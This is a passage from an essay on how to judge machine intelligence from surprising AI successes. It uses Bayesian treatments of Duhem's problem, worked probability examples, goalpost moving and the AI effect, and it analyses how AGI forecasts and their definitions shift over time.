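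The refusal is consistent if the designers hold only that a system with general intelligence would do well at ARC. On this view, a failure counts against general intelligence if the setup is fair, but a success does not establish it. Inferring general intelligence from the score would require the converse, that only a system with general intelligence could do well, and the designers did not claim this for ARC-AGI-3. But if the tests can only count against general intelligence, they cannot by themselves show when a machine has it.

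### What the statistics cannot settle

A test can be invariant without measuring intelligence. A tape measure, for example, gives people of equal height the same reading in every decade. Factor analysis finds what a set of subtests have in common, so its result depends on which subtests people choose. If a habit such as classifying animals by type spreads through a population and improves scores on only one subtest, the analysis assigns the gain to that subtest's intercept because the other subtests didn't share it, whether or not the habit is part of intelligence.

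Even a definition as explicit as Chollet's leaves the same choice open, because there are many kinds of efficiency. In its most action-efficient run, Astra used on average about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra was therefore about twice as efficient as people in actions, but cost at least seventeen times as much per game. Better statistics could make either comparison more exact, but could not show which of them measures intelligence.

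## How far a success should move each belief

When Astra finished the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people need, ARC Prize could immediately say which of its hypotheses had failed. Usually it is harder to tell which belief was wrong. Someone who expected Deep Blue to lose in 1997 may have reasoned that champion chess requires general ability and that Deep Blue had none. Deep Blue's win showed only that at least one of those beliefs was false.

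The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. A physicist needs a group of hypotheses to derive a prediction, and when the prediction fails, "experiment does not show him the one that must be changed" (quoted in Mayo, 1997, *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*). Quine later extended the point from physics to everything we believe. People cannot identify the false belief by logic alone, but they also have opinions about how likely each belief was beforehand and how well the alternatives would explain the surprise.

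### How probability divides the blame

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling argued that these opinions are enough to divide the blame. His example was the moon, which seems to speed up very slightly over the centuries. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers celebrated. In the 1850s John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected theory explained only about half the effect. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and blamed an assumption they had barely noticed making, that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation are too weak to matter.

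Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, reworks the sum for a typical astronomer of the time, who is 90 per cent confident in Newton's theory and 60 per cent confident that the tides are negligible. If the tides do matter, the extra speeding-up is no surprise. If they are negligible, Newton's theory rules it out, and only about 2 per cent of the rival theories, weighted by how plausible they seemed, would produce it. There are four combinations, and each keeps its starting probability multiplied by how well it explains the moon:

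- Newton right, tides negligible: 0.54 × 0 = 0
- Newton right, tides matter: 0.36 × 1 = 0.36
- Newton wrong, tides negligible: 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.0012
- Newton wrong, tides matter: 0.04 × 1 = 0.04

These add up to 0.4012. Newton's theory is right in 0.36 of that total, so confidence in it falls from 0.9 to 0.897 (0.36 / 0.4012). The tides are negligible in only 0.0012 of the total, so confidence in that assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003 (0.0012 / 0.4012).

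The assumption loses most of its probability even if it starts as the firmer belief. When Dorling starts Newton's theory at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.067. Newton's theory was protected because its rivals could not explain the moon's speeding-up either. If all of them had predicted it, Newton's theory would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.78. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers would become poorer under capitalism. Plenty of rival theories predicted that workers would become richer, so Marx's theory lost much of its credibility when they did.

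### A machine proves a theorem

The same method works for a machine's surprising success. Suppose a forecaster is waiting to see whether a new machine will prove a famous conjecture. Let G be the claim that the machine has general ability, and R the bridge claim that proving the conjecture requires general ability. She gives G a probability of 0.1 and R a probability of 0.8, and treats the two as independent.

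She also needs to estimate how likely a proof is in each case. If the machine has general ability, she puts the chance at 0.5, since even a very able machine might fail. If it lacks general ability and the task doesn't require it, she puts the chance at 0.2, since a narrow method might succeed. If it lacks general ability and the task does require it, she puts the chance at 0.001, to allow for a fluke or hidden human help.

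The machine proves the conjecture. She then tries it on ordinary jobs, such as running a hotel's front desk, and it fails. She had put the chance of such a failure at 0.1 if the machine has general ability and 0.8 if it does not.

| Combination | Starting probability | Chance of a proof | Probability after the proof | Chance of failing the ordinary jobs | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
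| General ability; task requires it | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.461 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| General ability; task does not require it | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.1 | 0.029 |
| No general ability; task requires it | 0.72 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 0.017 |
| No general ability; task does not require it | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.415 | 0.8 | 0.838 |

Her confidence in G is the sum of the first two rows. It rises from 0.1 to about 0.58 after the proof, then falls to about 0.15 after the failures. Her confidence in R is the sum of the first and third rows. It falls from 0.8 to about 0.47 after the proof, then to about 0.13 after the failures.

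The proof alone should lower confidence in both of the beliefs that made it surprising, because the machine might have general ability after all, or a narrow method might be enough. The machine's failures then make general ability a poor explanation of its whole record, much as the rivals to Newton's theory were a poor explanation of the moon's motion. Most of the lost confidence should therefore come from R, the belief that the proof requires general ability.

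### Lowering the bridge claim in hindsight

The second fall in R looks like special pleading. A machine's mistakes with some hotel bookings have made the forecaster much less confident that the theorem required general ability, even though hotel bookings have nothing to do with theorems. Critics of goalpost moving describe this sequence, in which people see a machine do something impressive, find something else it can't do, and decide that the first achievement was never so impressive.

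In this case the sequence is rational. Once the machine has proved the conjecture, G and R are no longer independent. If the machine has general ability, the proof reveals nothing about whether the task required it, and R keeps its old value of 0.8. If the machine has none, then R is almost certainly false, and its value is about 0.02. Her overall confidence in R is an average of these, weighted by her confidence in G:

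0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.02 ≈ 0.47

0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.02 ≈ 0.13

Evidence against general ability in this machine is therefore also evidence against the bridge claim. The order of events doesn't affect her final beliefs. If the machine had failed at the front desk first, G would have dropped to about 0.014 and R would have stayed at 0.8. The proof would then have lowered R to 0.13 in a single step, and nobody would have accused her of changing her mind to suit herself.

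She could also have written down all these numbers before either result, as Anna could have before the Deep Blue match. People like Ben, who would not have given such numbers beforehand, cannot use this defence.

Suppose instead that the machine runs the front desk well and does the other jobs too. The chance of this is 0.9 if the machine has general ability and 0.2 if it doesn't, so G rises to about 0.86 and R recovers to about 0.69. More successes of the same kind would bring R back towards 0.8 but never above it, because success by a machine that certainly has general ability is no evidence about whether the task could be done without it. Hofstadter's reactions fit this pattern, since he gave up the bridge claim for chess but was more inclined to keep it for language.

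### How far to trust the numbers

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens tried to isolate the part of the change that comes purely from the refutation. If all that a person learns is that two beliefs, h and a, are not both true, then

new P(h) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) ÷ (1 − P(h) × P(a | h))

where P(a | h) is the person's confidence in a on the supposition that h is true. Take h to be the belief that the machine lacks general ability, at 0.9, and a to be R, at 0.8. The formula lowers h to 0.64, which raises G to 0.36, and the matching formula for R lowers it to 0.29. This result needs no guesses about how often narrow methods or able machines succeed.

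Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that the simplification is much stronger than it looks and leaves out too much of Duhem's problem. They have a point in this example, because the proof does more than rule out one combination. It is also more likely if the machine has general ability (0.5) than if a narrow method happens to be enough (0.2). Including that difference raises the probability of G from 0.36 to 0.58, so the formula would lead the forecaster to think that the machine probably lacks general ability when it probably has it.

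The guess of 0.2 for narrow methods also matters a lot. Suppose a second forecaster agrees with the first about everything else but puts this chance at 0.02, because he thinks a narrow method would be very hard to find even if one exists. After the proof and the failures, he has G at about 0.59 and R at about 0.54. The two forecasters started with the same confidence in both beliefs and saw the same evidence, but he now thinks the machine probably has general ability and she thinks it probably does not. They might argue about what intelligence is without noticing that their disagreement comes from how easy they think narrow methods are to find.

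Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks this flexibility makes the approach unsuitable for assigning blame. She calls Dorling's exercise a homework problem, in which one looks for degrees of belief that justify what scientists concluded. A scientist who swapped the degrees of belief in the theory and the assumption would blame the theory instead. In her view, scientists require separate evidence against an assumption before they let anyone blame it, rather than settling the question by reporting their confidence. That evidence must come from a test whose result doesn't depend on how much they like the main theory.

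This is right as advice about what to do next, and it is compatible with the calculation. Researchers could test the bridge claim directly by training a system on nothing but mathematics, checking that it can do nothing else, and seeing whether it finds the proof. If it did, R would be false whatever anyone thought of the original machine. Deep Blue was a test of this sort for chess, since nobody had to estimate the chance that it had general ability. Until researchers run such a test for mathematics, people still have to believe something about R, and the calculation at least exposes inconsistent combinations of beliefs.

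### When the meaning changes

The calculation assumes that G keeps the same meaning throughout. If the forecaster decides after the proof that general ability also requires understanding what one is doing, she has a stricter claim, G*, which the calculation does not cover. To work out how probable G* is, she needs a new starting probability and new chances of success, which her numbers for G do not supply.

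This gives a way to catch some changes of meaning. On her original numbers, a proof is about twelve times as likely if the machine has general ability (0.5) as if it doesn't (0.041, averaging over whether the task requires general ability), so the proof alone must raise her confidence in G. If she has seen only the proof and says the machine is now *less* likely to have general ability, she has either made a mistake or started talking about G*. Failures at other jobs could lower her confidence in G without a mistake or a change of meaning.

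G* might be worth adopting because it is a more useful concept, as Carnap would say, or closer to what people care about. But the proof is not evidence for a definition in the way it is evidence for G. She can avoid confusion by reporting both her confidence that the machine has general ability in the old sense and her confidence that it has it in the new sense. A fall from 0.58 in the old sense to 0.05 in the new sense comes from changing the definition, so it is not evidence about the machine.

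### Possibilities nobody had listed

A similar difficulty arises when words keep their meanings but someone thinks of a new possibility. Suppose that, after the proof, a colleague suggests the machine may be able to learn almost anything whose results it can check, and little else. The forecaster had never considered this. She had asked what the task needs at a minimum, and had given general ability a probability of 0.8 and large-scale search 0.2.

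Philosophers call this *awareness growth*. It can split an old possibility into finer ones or add one that nobody had included. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* examines a proposed rule for both cases, *Reverse Bayesianism*, under which the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. If the forecaster gives the colleague's idea 0.3, she must divide the remaining 0.7 in the old ratio of four to one, which gives 0.56 for general ability and 0.14 for search.

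That seems wrong here. She favoured general ability largely because search looked too weak and she couldn't think of anything else. Now that she has another explanation, general ability should lose more probability than search does, and 0.5 and 0.2 would be a reasonable division. Steele and Stefánsson give an everyday example. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then points out that they might be planning your surprise birthday party. You have no new evidence, but an affair now looks less likely compared with an ordinary warm friendship.

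In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew describes a counterexample by Anna Mahtani in which the rule gives an absurd answer. You are staying with Bob, who rents his flat, and hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so you give probability ½ to "the singer is Bob" and also ½ to "the singer is a tenant". You then realise there may be a second tenant. The rule keeps the old ratios the same, so the two probabilities must remain equal, which leaves no probability that the singer is the second tenant.

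One could repair the rule by restricting it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes that people work out how the new possibility changes the structure of the old ones before they assign probabilities. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox theory, on which becoming aware of something always refines a possibility one already had, even if that possibility was only "something else". The forecaster's 0.2 for narrow methods partly covered a possibility of this kind, since it had to include methods that nobody had invented. Schipper (2025) instead allows people to discard their old probabilities altogether when a new idea makes them doubt those probabilities enough.

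Pettigrew finds that the usual arguments for updating on evidence, when applied to new possibilities, support quite different rules, some too weak and others too strict. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to new ideas much less than our response to new evidence. The forecaster can still ask what probability she would have given her colleague's idea if she had thought of it before the proof, and update from there. But because she already knows the result, she could easily set that probability too high for an idea that explains it. It is safer to find out what the idea predicts about tasks the machine has not yet tried.

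### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, noticed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, "a chorus of critics" would reply that it wasn't thinking. *The AI effect today* (2025) quotes her remark and studies similar denials about recent systems. Calling this pattern the AI effect does not imply that people are wrong to downgrade a task once machines can do it.

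Its best-known statement comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, in about 1970. According to Tesler, in *CV*, he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", though people usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. The misquotation could be a joke about a research field, since software that reads printed text or recognizes speech tends to stop being called AI once it works well. Tesler's version is about intelligence. He blamed people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and therefore have to find another description for whatever a machine or an animal can do.

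Scientific American attributes a similar explanation to Hofstadter, who argued that people demote tasks to mechanical abilities in order to keep humanity special. *The AI effect today* finds another motive, an aversion to the idea that intelligence is a material, computational process. Some people surely have these motives, but that is not evidence that they are wrong to demote a task. The forecaster had neither motive, and after the proof and the failures she too stopped treating the theorem as a sign of general ability.

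A better test for bias is what people expect next. Suppose someone has been 80 per cent confident in each of ten bridge claims, about ten different tasks, and has had to give up each one after a narrow machine did the task. Each retreat may have been reasonable. But if she is still 80 per cent confident in an eleventh claim, she has not used the ten failures to reassess her own judgement. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes one knows nothing else about the trials, gives the eleventh claim a 1 in 12 chance of being true. That is probably too low, because the tasks that machines have not yet done may differ from those they did first. But someone who wants to stay at 80 per cent should be able to say what the difference is.

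### Learning from a false summit, or evading the result

The essay *Summits and Goalposts* defends some goalpost moving by comparing it to climbing. What looks like the top of a mountain from below may be a *false summit*, with the real one behind it, and climbers find out only when they get there. The essay's example comes from a graduate seminar about friendship with chatbots. One student had close friends whom they knew only through text, so it seemed that a chatbot might be a friend in the same way. Thinking about this, the student realized they had assumed that they and a friend would meet if one of them travelled to where the other lived. The student would have been hurt if a friend had come to town without getting in touch.

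This case is persuasive because the hurt does not depend on chatbots. The student already treated an expectation like this as part of friendship, and the comparison with a machine revealed it. But an evasive critic could also claim that a new requirement had been there all along, so we need a way to distinguish the student's case from the critic's.

*Summits and Goalposts* borrows a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos for judging how scientists change a theory when observations contradict it. Lakatos called a line of research *progressive* if its changes lead to new predictions that succeed, and *degenerating* if they only make the theory fit what has already been observed. Astronomers who believed that the planets circle the Earth kept adding smaller circles to the orbits, which made the theory fit the observations but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's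 theory predicted, other astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Gershman (2019) also cites Neptune to show that an assumption added to rescue a theory can lead to a discovery.

This suggests asking what a new standard of intelligence predicts that the old one did not. It also seems useful to check whether the standard was stated before the machine's result, because then it can't have been chosen to exclude that machine, and whether its defenders would apply it to people. If they would not, the standard is probably not about intelligence.

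*Summits and Goalposts* treats Chollet's ARC tests as a progressive case, and they do well on all three counts. For each version, the designers describe something they expect to be hard for machines, publish it before machines have succeeded at it, and check that people can do it.

A remark reported in late November 2026 is much worse. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) recounts a conversation at a social gathering less than a week after the news of the Riemann proof. A fellow researcher said that AI is of course incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has ever come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström writes that goalpost moving has never been "as intense and frantic as it is now". He imagines the same colleague dismissing an AI that is enclosing the sun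 in solar collectors because it has not yet colonized the Milky Way.

The colleague's standard yields almost no predictions that anyone could check soon. As Häggström points out, a question becomes as famous as the Riemann hypothesis through a social process that takes years, and the best models had been capable of independent research in mathematics for less than a year. A machine could have asked a wonderful question in June and still failed the test in November because the question had not had time to become famous.

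Few mathematicians have posed a question of that rank, so by this standard nearly all of them would lack creativity too. Häggström gives no sign that the colleague had mentioned the requirement before the proof. Toby Ord, by contrast, had described choosing questions as a deeper kind of mathematical work in August, so the idea can be a prediction from him even if it is an excuse from the colleague.

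One could turn the colleague's remark into a fair test. Mathematicians could read a mixed list of new questions from machines and colleagues, without knowing which were which, and choose the ones they would most like to work on. Both machines and people could pass or fail this test within a year.

Häggström's criticism of his colleague is therefore fair, but one conversation is weak evidence that goalpost moving in general has become more frantic. Faster progress alone would make it more frequent. If machines reach ten old standards in a year instead of one, people will have ten occasions to revise their standards, and even a completely honest crowd would seem to be doing it all the time. The defence of false summits has a similar weakness, because even if some retreats teach us something, a particular retreat may not have. A person who claims to have learned something should be able to say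 what they now expect that they did not expect before.

A new standard of intelligence can be proposed honestly, pass these checks, and still be wrong. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, reports that Lakatos himself conceded that people can defend any central theory "progressively" by blaming suitable assumptions. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped to predict Neptune, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit. His proposal was honest and testable, but Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the oddities instead.

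### Why it matters who chose the task

Machines succeed first at the tasks that suit them, which are often not the ones people find easiest. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People who judge machines by their most striking successes are therefore looking at a sample biased toward the machines' particular strengths.

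Suppose a narrow machine has a 5 per cent chance of solving any given famous problem, and a machine with general ability has a 50 per cent chance. Suppose also that, for either machine, solving one problem doesn't change the chance of solving another.

| What people report | Chance if narrow | Chance if general | How many times likelier if general |
|---|---|---|---|
| It solved the one problem named in advance | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
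| It solved at least one of six named in advance | 0.26 | 0.98 | 3.7 |
| It solved at least one of 100 famous problems | 0.994 | Almost 1 | 1.006 |

If a machine solves the problem that everyone was watching, that is strong evidence of general ability. News that a machine has solved *some* famous problem is almost no evidence, because even a narrow machine would very probably have solved at least one. People can recover most of the lost information by also counting the failures, since a narrow machine would solve about five of the 100 problems and a general one about fifty. But developers announce solutions more readily than failed attempts.

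Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, said that after earlier results "you could reasonably ask" whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easier for it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He argued that the Riemann hypothesis was different because, over three decades, people had named it in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

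Yudkowsky doesn't count who named what, but there is some independent support for his claim. Häggström recalls that at a seminar in September 2025, someone asked whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, and he predicted that an AI would. People also had not chosen the problem in the belief that machines were about to solve it. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a solution in about 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many of them seldom update their forecasts, so they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier than that, though still well after 2026.

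Naming a problem in advance prevents people from picking out a success afterwards, but it does not confirm the bridge claim. The forecaster had also named her conjecture in advance, and she still ended up thinking that it had probably never required general ability. Yudkowsky's conclusion is narrower than general ability. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he worries because this includes making AI better at making AI. This resembles the possibility that the forecaster's colleague suggested, a machine that can learn almost anything whose results it can check. On this view, AI would progress rapidly in programming and more slowly at a hotel's front desk, where nobody can easily score a month of promises to guests.

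Sceptics can select evidence as well. If they try a machine on fifty ordinary jobs and report only that it failed at one of them, they have given almost no evidence against general ability. If the chance of failure at each job is 0.1, as the forecaster assumes, and the jobs are independent, a machine with general ability would fail at least one of the fifty more than 99 per cent of the time. The report would therefore leave her confidence in G at about 0.58. Her confidence fell to 0.15 only because she had chosen the jobs before she saw the results.

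## Forecasts whose key term may change before the date arrives

Choosing the jobs before seeing the results keeps a single test fair, but AI forecasts run for years, and in that time a forecaster may change what she means by "general intelligence" without noticing. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, has published his reasoning often enough for others to check whether this happened to him. In December 2025 he defended changing the criteria for general intelligence, and eleven months later he moved his forecast years earlier.

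### Patel's two positions

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, defined AGI as the ability to completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He had thought that general understanding, reasoning and few-shot learning (picking up a task from a few examples) would be enough. Models had made great progress on all three, but people were still doing the jobs. He concluded that "there's more to intelligence and labor than I previously realized".

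The part about labour is a change in beliefs about tasks. Patel illustrated it with a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed what makes workers valuable. They learn many such small skills on the job, often specific to one laboratory or company, and a separate training programme for each would not be worth building.

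Patel's change of mind about intelligence is harder to classify. If he came to believe that intelligence, in the sense he had always given the word, includes learning from experience, he changed his theory of intelligence. But he also wrote that his previous definition of AGI had been "too narrow", meaning that it required too little, and that models had in many ways surpassed what he would once have called AGI. In that case he openly changed the concept. If he had forecast AGI by the end of 2025, the forecast might have come nearly true under his old definition but would have been plainly false under the new one.

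Patel's evidence was how little AI companies earned. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he reasoned that companies would spend trillions on machines that could replace them, yet the AI companies' revenue was smaller by a factor of about ten thousand. Some people attribute the gap to slow adoption, but Patel argued, following the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, that skilled immigrants find work quickly and a machine with human abilities ought to be easier to take on than a person. The gap is evidence about what the models could do at work, and it bears on the definition of AGI only if AGI already means the ability to do that work.

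Patel (2026) recalled in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

A looser use of words cannot explain this change, because Patel was now giving an earlier date for a harder target. In December 2025 he had expected AGI in "the next decade or two". Superintelligence in this sense is harder to reach than his AGI, since a machine as good as the best experts in every field could presumably do 95 per cent of knowledge work.

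Patel changed his belief about AI research. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could discover how to build AGI while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. By November 2026 he expected something close to that. Part of his evidence came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It had found that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it used AI in its research. The other large part came from mathematics. He says models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He thinks AI research rewards the same mixture of persistence and wide knowledge as mathematics, so this is another change of task theory.

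Patel's opinion of existing machines did not change. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) called GPT-6 "also narrow intelligence", like GPT-3 before it, because it could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. He judged it by much the same standard as the year before, whether it could do a person's job, and neither lowered that standard because the mathematics impressed him nor raised it to exclude the machine.

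### The same limits, read the other way

Patel agreed with Ord's essay that there was little evidence of machines asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Ord's essay draws attention to the work that remains, but Patel emphasized how much machines had done without either ability, since they had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

Like Hofstadter with chess, Patel gave up the belief that a task requires a certain ability. People usually do this to play down a machine, but Patel did it to move his forecast earlier. He was asking what machines would get done, and a missing ability matters less to that if fewer tasks need it.

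The step shortens the forecast only if AI research resembles proving theorems more than founding fields, and Patel argues that it does. Mathematicians want to understand things, whereas an AI company wants any recipe that trains a better model, even one nobody can explain, and he thinks recent progress in AI has needed little new theory. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel was answering, replied that someone has to define a measure before a machine can improve on it, and that making fuzzy concepts measurable is most of the work of making AGI. Patel offered several measures: how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. Researchers already rely on the first. The other two are closer to what Patel means by general ability, so Wu's question is whether a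 model that improves on the first would also improve on them.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts much of Patel's premise. He expects models to become superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, which he thinks will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". He and Patel therefore agree about many of the tasks machines will take over next, but they disagree about whether superhuman engineering is enough to produce a new kind of machine. A forecaster could assign that claim its own probability.

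### A forecast that should have moved

Suppose a forecaster believes that general AI is impossible until machines have done a certain set of tasks. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that machines will do them by her chosen date, and a 0.8 chance of general AI by that date if they do. Her forecast is

0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

Machines then do all the tasks years early. The first number becomes 1, so her forecast should rise to 0.8, or a little higher because more time remains than she had assumed. If she announces 0.3 instead, she has cut the second number from 0.8 to 0.3, even though she seems hardly to have changed her mind. The machines' success cannot justify that cut on its own, because 0.8 was already her estimate for the case in which they succeeded.

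She needs separate evidence, and the likeliest source is how the machines succeeded. Her 0.8 may have been an average. Perhaps she thought that if the tasks were done at all, there was a 0.8 chance that a broadly capable system would do them, which would make general AI by the date 0.95 likely, and a 0.2 chance that some narrow method would, which would make it only 0.2 likely:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8

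If she is certain the method was narrow, she can consistently lower her forecast to 0.2, below what it was before the machines succeeded, and she should. A forecast of 0.3 means she is about 87 per cent sure the method was narrow. She could defend that figure by pointing to the machines' failures at unrelated jobs, as in the earlier example of the conjecture and the hotel's front desk.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, drew a distinction of this kind before the event. In *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math* (2026), an interview recorded before any machine had solved a Millennium Prize problem, Patel recalled asking him three years earlier whether a machine that won Olympiad gold would be AGI. Sanderson had said it would be one more benchmark. Patel now asked whether a machine could solve a Millennium Prize problem and still be unable to do much of the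 work people do.

Sanderson said the implications of an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would depend on how the proof worked. The physicist Freeman Dyson once recognized that a formula the number theorist Hugh Montgomery had found, related to the hypothesis, also appeared in the mathematics of atomic nuclei. If a machine proved the hypothesis by making a similar connection between fields, Sanderson would learn little about its prospects in office work. If it had to build a large new theory, he would be surprised not to see the same ability elsewhere in the economy. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on 20 November, and mathematicians cannot yet say which kind it is. When they can, they will be able to hold Sanderson to his answer.

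Patel admitted in the same interview to "totally moving the goalpost". He had once asked why models that knew so much never connected ideas to make a discovery. After one of them disproved the unit distance conjecture, he looked for a harder test, such as coming up with interesting problems. His admission lets other people compare his forecasts from before and after the change, but it doesn't justify the harder test.

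### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

A forecaster's probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Our forecaster's 0.32 satisfies this rule. She has a 0.4 chance of seeing the tasks done and moving to 0.8, and a 0.6 chance of reaching the date with the tasks undone and moving to 0.

Suppose she knows from experience that whenever machines reach a goal, she finds something else they lack. She can then predict that if they do these tasks, she will say 0.3, which makes her expected later forecast 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Either her forecast today should be 0.12 instead of 0.32, or she would be wrong to say 0.3 later.

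Patel expected to retreat again. In December 2025 he predicted that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience at work, which he regarded as the main thing missing. He predicted that their models would then earn hundreds of billions of dollars. But he also expected to be saying that they still needed "X, Y, and Z" to reach trillions, so he cannot treat continual learning as the last obstacle.

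Patel did not, as far as his dates show. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years and AGI ten or twenty, which left room for obstacles he could not name. Expecting unknown problems is reasonable if the schedule allows for them. But a forecaster who expects their definition of AGI to become stricter should not give a date only for the present definition, as though it would last. They should adopt the stricter definition now or give a date for each.

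Within a year, Patel's forecast had moved in the other direction. He may still have followed the rule in 2025, since people who have allowed for everything they expect can still be surprised.

The rule also applies only to the probability of a fixed event, not to the median date. If a forecaster gives general AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each coming year until it arrives, her median date is between six and seven years away. If a year passes without it, the median moves a year later, as she was 90 per cent sure it would. Her probability that it arrives within the original four years also falls, from 34 per cent to 27, because only three of those years remain. But there was a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive in the first year and raise that probability to 100 per cent, so the weighted average of the two outcomes is still 34. A median date that keeps receding is therefore not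 proof of bad forecasting.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* applies similar reasoning to other people's forecasts. The essay charts how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind the scenario AI 2027, pushed their dates back during 2025 and pulled them forward in 2026. It treats hunches about how forecasters may update soon as evidence for updating now. That is sound if the hunches are good, but the forecasters changed direction twice in a short time, which suggests that their latest change is poor evidence of what their next one will be.

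### One event, two dates

Forecasters can also mean different things by the same term at the same time. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked each of them one of two questions. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50 per cent in 2047. The others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable by the same standard, and their combined forecast reached 50 per cent in 2116.

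The researchers gave these dates before the results of 2025 and 2026, but the 69-year gap is still instructive. If an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. Each researcher answered only one of the questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

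The wording probably made people think of different things. "Task" suggests something short with a clear result. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Over the year since the previous survey, the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, a change of 13 years, while the date for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116, a change of 48. If one expert gave 2047 as the date for "human-level AI" and another gave 2116, they might argue about the technology before noticing that they had answered different questions.

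### Tasks, occupations, revenue and named properties

Forecasts about tasks are the easiest to check. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed her January forecast that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, and Cotra already thought she had been much too conservative. METR's estimate was rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, she could recognize her error without deciding whether the model was intelligent.

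Forecasts about occupations are closer to what most people want to know, but they are harder to score. A job includes work that nobody has written down, and someone has to decide how much of it a machine can leave undone and still count as having automated the job.

Revenue is an attractive test because anyone can look it up, but Patel's version is weakened by his own expectation that competition between AI companies will stay fierce. If several companies sold equally good replacements for an accountant, they would undercut one another until the price approached the cost of running the machine. Revenue could then stay far below the accountants' wages even if the machines could do everything the accountants did. Trillions in revenue would therefore be strong evidence that the machines are useful, but a smaller figure would be weaker evidence that they lack some ability.

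Terms such as "superintelligence" or "general ability" come closest to what people hope for or fear, but they are also the easiest to redefine. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares several researchers' forecast dates under a single definition: machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It concedes that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the researchers. Their dates may therefore differ partly because they define the term differently.

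### What the current forecasts leave undefined

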